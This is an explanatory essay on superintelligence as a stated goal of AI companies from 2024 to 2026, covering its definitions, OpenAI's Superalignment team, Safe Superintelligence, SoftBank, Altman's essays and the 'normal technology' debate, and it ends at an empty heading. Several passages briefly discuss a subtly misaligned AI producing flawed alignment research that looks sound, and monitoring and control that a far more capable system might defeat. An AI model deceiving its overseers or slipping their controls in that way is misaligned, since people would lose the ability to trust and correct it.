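# Superintelligence as a declared goal of AI companies, 2024 to 2026

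## What superintelligence means and how the industry used the word before June 2024

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for most of its history it was discussed mainly by philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists. From June 2024, a growing number of AI companies said publicly that they were trying to build it. In October 2025 a broad coalition called for a ban on developing it, and by late 2026 some of the companies were proposing limits themselves.

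### Where the definition comes from

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. The mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good expected that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

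Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes this condition, while the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends the same quotation just before it. Good also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good wrongly guessed that it would arrive by 2000, but the guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks sound today, when the leading AI systems are all neural networks.

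*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no single person can. Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and that they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book gives a shorter definition: any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

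Chalmers offered a rough scale for how far a machine's intelligence might exceed a human's. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The mouse comparison gives an engineer nothing to measure. The scale also assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare amounts of it between very different systems. Chalmers granted that someone might reject this, and adopted it as a simplifying assumption.

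### AGI and narrow systems

Superintelligence is easy to confuse with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or with a program that beats every human at one task. Chess programs are an example of the second kind. Bostrom recounts that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play chess successfully, and that the resulting program could only play chess. In the 1950s, several experts had thought that building a successful chess machine would mean understanding the core of human intellect.

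In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a grid that scores performance and generality separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. The grid's top level is for systems that outperform all humans. The narrow systems listed at that level are the chess engine Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The general entry is artificial superintelligence (ASI, another name for superintelligence), marked "not yet achieved". This top level is easier to reach than superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because a system that beat everyone at everything by a small margin would qualify.

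*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a far higher bar, describing superintelligence as a system more intelligent and more capable than large organisations of humans. Bostrom had mentioned organisations only to explain why they are not superintelligences. A machine that outperformed any single scientist in every field might still be far less capable than a research institute with thousands of staff. Two people who agree on when superintelligence will arrive may therefore have quite different machines in mind.

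### Recursive self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Bostrom added reasons to expect this loop to run quickly once AI reaches human level. Faster chips would speed up the AI systems doing the research, funding would rise, and one system could copy a skill from another instead of learning it.

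Chalmers repeats a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' working time, and that the designers are AI programs running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is 4, so speed would be infinite after four years. That is physically impossible, and Chalmers concludes only that speed might approach its physical limits in a fairly short time. The argument's weak spot is its assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and every doubling takes two years. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down.

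The calculation also concerns speed, and a faster mind is not necessarily a better one. Bostrom's 1998 paper uses "weak superintelligence" for an intellect that runs much faster than a human brain but has about the same abilities. Good's stronger conclusion requires machines to keep getting better at design, and nobody in the 1960s or the 1990s had data on whether they would. In surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, researchers' combined answers put a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 75% within thirty. Bostrom expected a faster transition, but warned that the samples were small and might be unrepresentative.

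The definition of superintelligence does not require this loop. *From AGI to ASI* lists recursive improvement as one of four routes, along with scaling up AGI, finding new kinds of AI, and combining many AI systems into a collective. Chalmers also did not think superintelligence was inevitable. His argument in *The Singularity* holds only "absent defeaters", which include a decision by people not to build superintelligence.

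### How the word went away and came back

Academics mostly ignored the idea of superintelligence. Chalmers observed in 2010 that the discussion had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and he suspected that its "highly speculative flavor" had put scholars off. Two of today's leading AI companies nevertheless started out among people who took the idea seriously.

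Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, is the clearest case. In June 2008 Legg defended a doctoral thesis in Switzerland on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The thesis has the same title as the university's notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Edge's biographical note *Shane Legg*, which also mentions Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, gives Legg's field as theoretical models of super intelligent machines. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Legg also proposed the milder term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, without knowing that someone called Gubrud had already used it.

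The sequence was quicker at OpenAI. In 2015 its future chief executive, Sam Altman, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December Altman and Elon Musk became co-chairs of the new OpenAI. Its launch statement, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. A personal blog and a launch announcement serve different purposes, so the difference in wording may not mean much, but the gentler vocabulary lasted. Over the following years AGI became the industry's public name for its long-term aim, and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 most of the attention went to products.

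AGI had also needed to gain acceptance as a goal. Bostrom's 2014 book quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson complaining that concern for "respectability" had pushed researchers towards modest tools and away from human-level machines. *From AGI to ASI* says that human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations over the past decade. Superintelligence went through a similar change a few years later.

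OpenAI began using the word "superintelligence" publicly again in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used it for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by joining a project run by governments or by agreeing on a maximum yearly rate of growth in AI capability. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect and audit any effort above a certain threshold. Weaker models would not need licences or audits. Finally, they called for a technical method for making a superintelligence safe, which did not exist.

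The three gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are enormous, the cost falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. They wrote that a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Bostrom had raised much the same possibility in 1998, that profit, curiosity and ideology would defeat any attempt at a ban.

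This second reason is hard to reconcile with the proposals in the same document. An authority that can inspect every large AI project, track its computing power and energy, and limit its yearly progress already has much of what it would need to enforce a halt. The argument is stronger if building superintelligence eventually becomes cheap enough to do without inspectors noticing, but then the limit on yearly progress fails too. The document's writers also had an obvious stake in whether a halt seemed feasible.

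Later that week Brockman told a Goldman Sachs conference that it was time to think about the logical conclusion of the work, "not just general intelligence, but what we call super intelligence" (Goldman Sachs, *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’*, 2023). An article on the technology site The Decoder, *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, called superintelligence OpenAI's real goal but complained that the company had not defined the term. That reading is plausible, but it goes a little further than the founders did. They wrote about superintelligence mainly as something that was coming and that the world would have to govern, and "We are building this technology" could still mean AI in general.

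### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), led by Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent, and the team aimed to solve it for superintelligence within four years. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive within the decade, and that it could lead to human extinction. In a footnote, the company explained that it used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability, and so to aim at the harder problem.

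OpenAI described the difficulty as one of supervision. Developers at the time aligned their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI concluded that its existing techniques would not scale to systems much smarter than humans, because people would often be unable to judge such systems' answers.

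The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train this system, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and would study how models extend what they learn under supervision to tasks that nobody can check. To validate the system, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods caught them.

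This plan is Good's loop with safety research in place of capability research. It comes close to meeting Good's condition literally, since the machine would help work out how to keep machines under control. It also has the old problem that somebody must establish that the first automated researcher is trustworthy before relying on its work. A subtly misaligned one could produce alignment research that looks sound but is not. Starting at human level makes the checking easier, because people have some chance of following the work, but it was an open question whether the checking would be easy enough. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not promise success.

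OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. This was a large but fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold in that time, the pledge would come to 4% of the total. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved the team, a little over ten months into its planned four years. OpenAI had said from the start that other teams would contribute to alignment, so the closure did not mean that the work stopped, but it removed the one group with a public deadline and a stated share of the computing power. A month later Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and other developers were soon naming superintelligence as their goal without the ambiguity of 2023.

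Critics have long dismissed superintelligence as idle speculation. Companies are now trying to build it, but that does not by itself prove the critics wrong, because people can aim at things that are impossible or much further off than they believe. In 1965, I. J. Good sincerely thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none had appeared by 2000.

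## June 2024 to June 2025: Safe Superintelligence, SoftBank and OpenAI name the goal

On 19 June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever announced a company that would build only superintelligence. His co-founders at Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor and former AI executive at Apple. The Associated Press article *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* (2024) defined superintelligence as AI systems that are smarter than humans, a much lower bar than Bostrom's definition. SSI's founders did not define the term. Within a year, Masayoshi Son at SoftBank and Sam Altman at OpenAI had also declared superintelligence to be their companies' goal.

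### The straight shot

On its website, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product". Other developers, by contrast, train a model, sell access to it, and use the revenue and publicity to pay for the next one. Selling a model requires engineers to keep it running, sales staff, and researchers to work on the features customers want.

SSI's founders planned to sell nothing until they had a safe superintelligence. This would let them keep the team small, have everyone work on the research, and avoid rushing a system out to meet a launch date. They would have no revenue in the meantime, so they would depend on investors who were willing to wait for an unknown number of years. The founders wrote that their investors and business model were "aligned" with the goal.

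The founders also planned to develop safety and capability together, treating both as technical problems with engineering solutions. They would advance capability as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that he meant safety in the sense of nuclear safety, not the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation.

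This part of the plan is the vaguest. If safety must stay ahead, capability work sometimes has to pause, and "as fast as possible" could be quite slow. The founders did not say how they would measure safety's lead or who would decide that it had become too small. A company with no customers has less incentive to misstate the lead, though fewer people are in a position to notice if it does.

The plan looks like a response to Sutskever's time at OpenAI. When Jan Leike, who co-led the company's Superalignment team with him, resigned in May 2024, he complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Leike also accused OpenAI of failing to provide the computing power it had promised the team, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*. A company without products cannot put them ahead of safety, but it still has to pay for its computers.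 Hetzner noted that the founders had not explained how they would do so, how investors would earn a return, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI had.

### Three funding rounds

SSI had raised $1 billion by 4 September 2024, according to Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025). One backer was NFDG, the investment partnership of Gross and the technology investor Nat Friedman, so Gross was investing in a company he had co-founded. Nolan's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (2025) reported in February that Sutskever was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. The table follows the timeline in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts about AI.

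| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead) |
| July 2026 | about $5 billion, reported | undisclosed | Nvidia |

The rounds total about $8 billion, though some outlets give a lower figure. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), for example, puts it at "more than $7 billion". Nobody has reported a new valuation since April 2025.

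SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, though the company released nothing in that time. Investors may have seen promising results in private. They were certainly paying for Sutskever's record. He co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released ChatGPT. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $32 billion valuation was for his record and how much was for new research.

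In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI and failed. Gross left on 29 June and joined Meta's new superintelligence unit. Sutskever took over as chief executive, with Levy as president. He told staff and investors that SSI had the computing power and the team it needed, and that he was flattered by the rumoured offers but meant to see the work through.

### Sutskever has second thoughts

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He still liked staying out of the market, because competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change for two reasons. Superintelligence could take a long time to build, and it might be valuable for the world to see powerful AI before then. He argued that people understand what AI can do better by watching it than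 by reading an essay about it.

Patel also argued that aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and Linux has fewer easily found bugs, mostly because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He could not think of a technology that became safe mainly because its designers thought hard about safety beforehand. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the question was what to release first. He said that over the previous year he had come to care more about deploying AI incrementally, and that this might affect the company's plans.

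This is a large concession, because SSI was protected from the market by having nothing to sell. If it first releases a weaker system so that people can get used to it, it will need many of the engineers and support staff it was designed to do without. If its first release is already a superintelligence, it will be learning from its early mistakes with the most dangerous system it has ever built. Sutskever did not say which kind of release he had in mind.

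Sutskever described the system he hoped to build as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Patel suggested that superintelligence, on this view, is a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do them all. This differs from the usual sense of superintelligence, because such a system would start out worse than an experienced professional at most things. It would outperform the best humans across fields only after it had learned many jobs, or after many copies had pooled what each had learned. Patel thought this pooling might produce a superintelligence even if the system never improved its own design.

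Sutskever would not explain how SSI hoped to build such a learner. He observed that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, and that people learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than AI models need, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either. He took this as a sign that some principle of machine learning is still to be found. He said he had opinions about what it was, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

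The two also argued about money. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies spend much of what they raise on running models for customers, and that their research is spread over many projects. He added that important ideas had needed little hardware. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, ran on no more than 64.

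These examples show only that a small group can find a good idea with little computing power. Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. SSI might therefore discover something important with $3 billion, but turning it into a superintelligence would probably take much more computing power.

### The Nvidia deal and what outsiders can check

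Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI and gave it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, which would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* reported that SSI expected to complete the increase within twelve months, and cited reports by Reuters and Bloomberg that Nvidia was investing roughly $5 billion.

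Nvidia said that it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. This is the closest SSI has come to an outside review, though Nvidia has not published anything about what it saw. Nvidia's judgment deserves some weight because it employs people who can assess such work and was staking billions of dollars on their opinion. But Nvidia also sells processors, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicted that the investment would flow back to Nvidia as SSI bought them. In that case, Nvidia risked less than the headline figure.

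Rumours of a first model followed in August. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said a launch was close. Globes reported that some investors were pressing for signs of progress, and that experts believed SSI had found a way for a model to update its own weights while it reads a document. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and they normally stay fixed after training. A model that could update them would fit Sutskever's description of a machine that learns on the job. SSI did not launch a model in August, and FutureSearch records that similar rumours in October also led to no launch.

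By 25 November 2026 SSI had about fifty employees and had released no model, product or research paper. FutureSearch estimated a 3% chance that it would release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance that it would still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. These are one forecaster's estimates, based on very little information.

Outsiders can confirm who runs SSI, who has invested in it and that Nvidia is supplying it with hardware, but they can't confirm anything about its technology, including whether it has a model that keeps learning, how capable its systems are, or whether safety is ahead of capability. Even Sequoia Capital's page on the company contains only SSI's slogan and two milestones, its founding and Sequoia's investment, both in 2024.

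SSI's silence is hard to interpret, because the company would look much the same from outside whether it had found nothing or had found something it didn't want competitors to copy. The lack of products is no evidence of failure, since SSI said in 2024 that it would not release any before superintelligence. The lack of published safety research is more troubling, because SSI could have shared some of this work without selling anything. Other developers are building powerful systems now, and they cannot use any partial solution SSI has found or point out the error if it is mistaken about having found one.

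### SoftBank puts a number on it

On 21 June 2024, two days after Sutskever's announcement, Masayoshi Son set out a similar ambition at the annual shareholders' meeting of SoftBank, the Japanese technology investment group he founded and runs. He expected AGI to be one to ten times as smart as a human and ASI to be 10,000 times as smart, and he thought ASI would arrive in about ten years. He told shareholders that he believed he was born to bring ASI about, and that he was completely serious.

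It is not clear what Son's number measures. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it makes no sense to call someone with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, or to multiply a score by 10,000. A ratio would make sense for speed, but a human-level mind running 10,000 times faster is what Bostrom called weak superintelligence. Son had also used his terms differently in October 2023, when "AGI" meant a machine ten times as intelligent as all of humanity put together. If people's intelligence could be added up, that machine would be about 80 billion times as intelligent as one person, far more than the 10,000 times he gave for ASI eight months later. The figure is best read as "enormously smarter", and in that sense Son's ASI does at least meet the usual definition of superintelligence.

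SoftBank's role in this history was mainly to provide money, most of it for OpenAI. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX in announcing Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In March it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2025, Son, who had spoken of ASI as a mission the year before, said that he wanted the company to become the leading platform provider for ASI within ten years.

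### Altman moves OpenAI's aim past AGI

In 2023, OpenAI's founders left it unclear whether superintelligence was their goal. Sam Altman later made it clear that it was, in three essays published on his personal websites over nine months.

In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer. The phrase is less precise than it sounds, since two thousand days from then would be early 2030 and five thousand would be mid-2038. He was confident that people would eventually build superintelligence, because deep learning had worked and kept improving as developers gave it more computing power and data. But he did not say that building it was now OpenAI's purpose.

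In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that it was starting to "turn our aim beyond that", to superintelligence. This is the best candidate for the date when OpenAI's stated aim moved past AGI. OpenAI's formal mission was still to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company had not announced that it had built AGI.

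Altman published the third essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, on 10 June 2025. He wrote of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". In January, superintelligence had been a new direction for the company. He also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that "the takeoff has started".

Takeoff usually refers to the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman was making a more modest claim, that human researchers were using AI to develop better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He reasoned that progress would be much faster if AI let researchers do ten years of work in one. He expected other feedback loops to help too, as AI revenue paid for more data centres and robots eventually built more robots.

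Altman's evidence for the research loop was that scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI. This is weak evidence, because people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Even if the scientists were right, the loop still depended on people to choose experiments and check results, and a project moves only as fast as its slowest step. In the calculation that Chalmers repeated, by contrast, AI programs do all the design work. Altman seems to have expected something slower, since he argues in the essay that each new wonder quickly becomes routine and the transition feels manageable to the people living through it.

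Altman suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that they can guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it plainly would not be.

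Altman acknowledged serious challenges, so he was not claiming that a good outcome was guaranteed. But Mowshowitz's complaint is persuasive when the essay is compared with OpenAI's plans for the Superalignment team two years earlier. Altman listed alignment as the first thing to do, but this time he gave no deadline, budget or method. If takeoff has already started, developers also may not be able to put alignment first.

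OpenAI soon began using the new vocabulary from Altman's essays in its business announcements. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed them. According to the announcement, carried by Robotics and Automation News, OpenAI would use the systems to train and run its next models "on the path to deploying superintelligence".

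Altman was still enthusiastic in July 2026, when he predicted that superintelligence would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, he and Greg Brockman were asking AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI can get, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

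## 2025: Critics call the concept incoherent, speculative or a sales pitch

While Masayoshi Son and Sam Altman were presenting superintelligence as their companies' goal, a number of academics argued that it was the wrong thing to aim at, or even to talk about. It is easy to lump these critics together as people who think AI is hype. In fact they made five different charges, and an answer to one often leaves the others standing:

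- Idle: nothing practical depends on whether superintelligence is possible.
- Speculative: there is no good evidence that anyone can build it, or that it is near.
- Incoherent: there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could be far above people.
- Unhelpful for policy: planning for superintelligence leads governments and researchers to do the wrong things.
- Promotional: companies talk about superintelligence to attract money and customers.

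A critic can't easily make all five criticisms at once. If talk of superintelligence misdirects governments and raises billions of dollars, then the concept does have practical consequences. And anyone who calls superintelligence unlikely must have a fairly definite idea of what it would be, which makes it hard to also call the concept incoherent.

### The normal-technology argument

The fullest version of the case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of more than 15,000 words by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they expect its effects on the economy to take decades. They argue that new methods may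 come quickly, but that the effects also depend on how fast companies can turn those methods into products and how fast people and institutions can change the way they work.

The essay's case against superintelligence itself is fairly short, and two of the main replies, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) and *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), quote it at length. Narayanan and Kapoor first object to the familiar picture of species ranked along a line of intelligence, with room above humans for a machine. They argue that intelligence is not well defined for comparing species, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". The writer Kevin Kelly had earlier made the same objection on his blog, The Technium, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. A single scale also describes existing machines badly. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence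 as Strange Intelligence* points out that such a scale places narrow AI below humans, even though narrow AI does some tasks better than they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor then define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people owe their abilities to their mastery of tools, not to their biology, and that AI is another tool. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with a person who can also use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than that person.

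Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that a capable system has little power until somebody gives it access to money, machinery or confidential data. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion piece from September 2025, explains that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is why they say so little about recursive self-improvement. They think auditing, monitoring and restricted access can keep people in control even if nobody solves alignment.

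Last, Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to leave as much room above human performance as chess, where speed matters and machines are much faster. Many outcomes are partly random, which leaves an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence can remove, and they think people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The other is that it will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

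The guide calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". It considers the concept incoherent if it means a very high position on a universal scale, because no such scale exists. If superintelligence means far outperforming people who have their own AI tools, the guide's position is that this won't happen, a prediction that evidence could disprove.

In discussing policy, Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments. They oppose drastic measures such as nonproliferation,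 which would restrict who can have powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would leave the market to fewer companies and make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A reviewer for the legal-scholarship site Jotwell concluded from the essay that new laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature.

Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to calling the concept idle. They write that they see no need to imagine the world beyond the advanced AI they describe, just as it would not have been useful to try to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. But they don't claim that progress will stop there, so their decision not to look further ahead is no reason to think that superintelligence won't come later. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly that largely agrees with them calls AGI and superintelligence "ill-defined and next to useless"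 as terms.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within about two years. Scott Alexander and the group's other writers answer the objection about scales with a joke paper from 2017. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is not well defined either, since a snake forty feet long and six inches wide might count as larger or smaller than a person depending on what one measures, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. In the same way, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

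Even if there are many separate cognitive skills, each with its own measure and no way to add them up, one mind still outranks another if it is better at every skill. A common scale is necessary only when each mind is better at some skills and worse at others. Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, so it requires a mind to be better at almost every skill, and it survives the objection that intelligence has no common scale. Chalmers's mouse comparison and Son's figure of 10,000 do need such a scale.

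*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the comparison between AI and people who have AI, calling it "approximately true by construction" because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. The essay's example is chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" teams of a human and a computer, and argued until at least 2017 that they could beat the best computers. According to the essay, the human had become useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. By their definition, a person who always defers is still at least as intelligent as the machine. The definition therefore cannot show who is making the decisions, which is what people who worry about superintelligence want to know.

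The two sides also disagree about how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about fifty uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a convicted person will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Writers at the AI Futures Project reply that people have bypassed institutions, and cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

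The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI companies using their latest models to speed up their own research. They can do this without a regulator's approval or a long procurement process, so slow adoption by hospitals would not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research would not remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

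The AI Futures Project's writers see no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should lie at the human level. Someone looking for that limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, by 2010 to "superforecasters" (amateurs with unusually good records), and by 2020 to teams of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the limit as a fixed number. Better polling and training improve human forecasts too, they say, and people can use whatever tools AI research produces. They claim that more computing power gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

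Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not beat trained teams with software at forecasting by a meaningful margin. The evidence so far is moving against this prediction but does not refute it. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already beat the median member of the public, and its straight-line projection has them matching superforecasters by mid-2027, which would still not refute the prediction. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about the listener, but winning someone over in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

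*AI is Not Normal Technology* has better counterexamples to the idea that machines far outperform people only where speed is decisive. It says that human accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40%, while AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also cites new mathematical proofs, including an OpenAI model's 2026 disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In both fields, people had been far from an irreducible limit but could not have known this until a machine did better.

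The AI Futures Project's writers also replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's two other conclusions. They agree that control without alignment is useful while AI is roughly at human level, but doubt it would hold against a much more capable adversary, just as a good password stops an ordinary hacker but not a national intelligence agency. They also reject the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The writers recall people in early 2020 who dismissed warnings of a coronavirus pandemic because they rested on unproven assumptions. They admit that this example is hand-picked, but they are right that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no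 reason to act as if it were safe.

### The charge that it is a sales pitch

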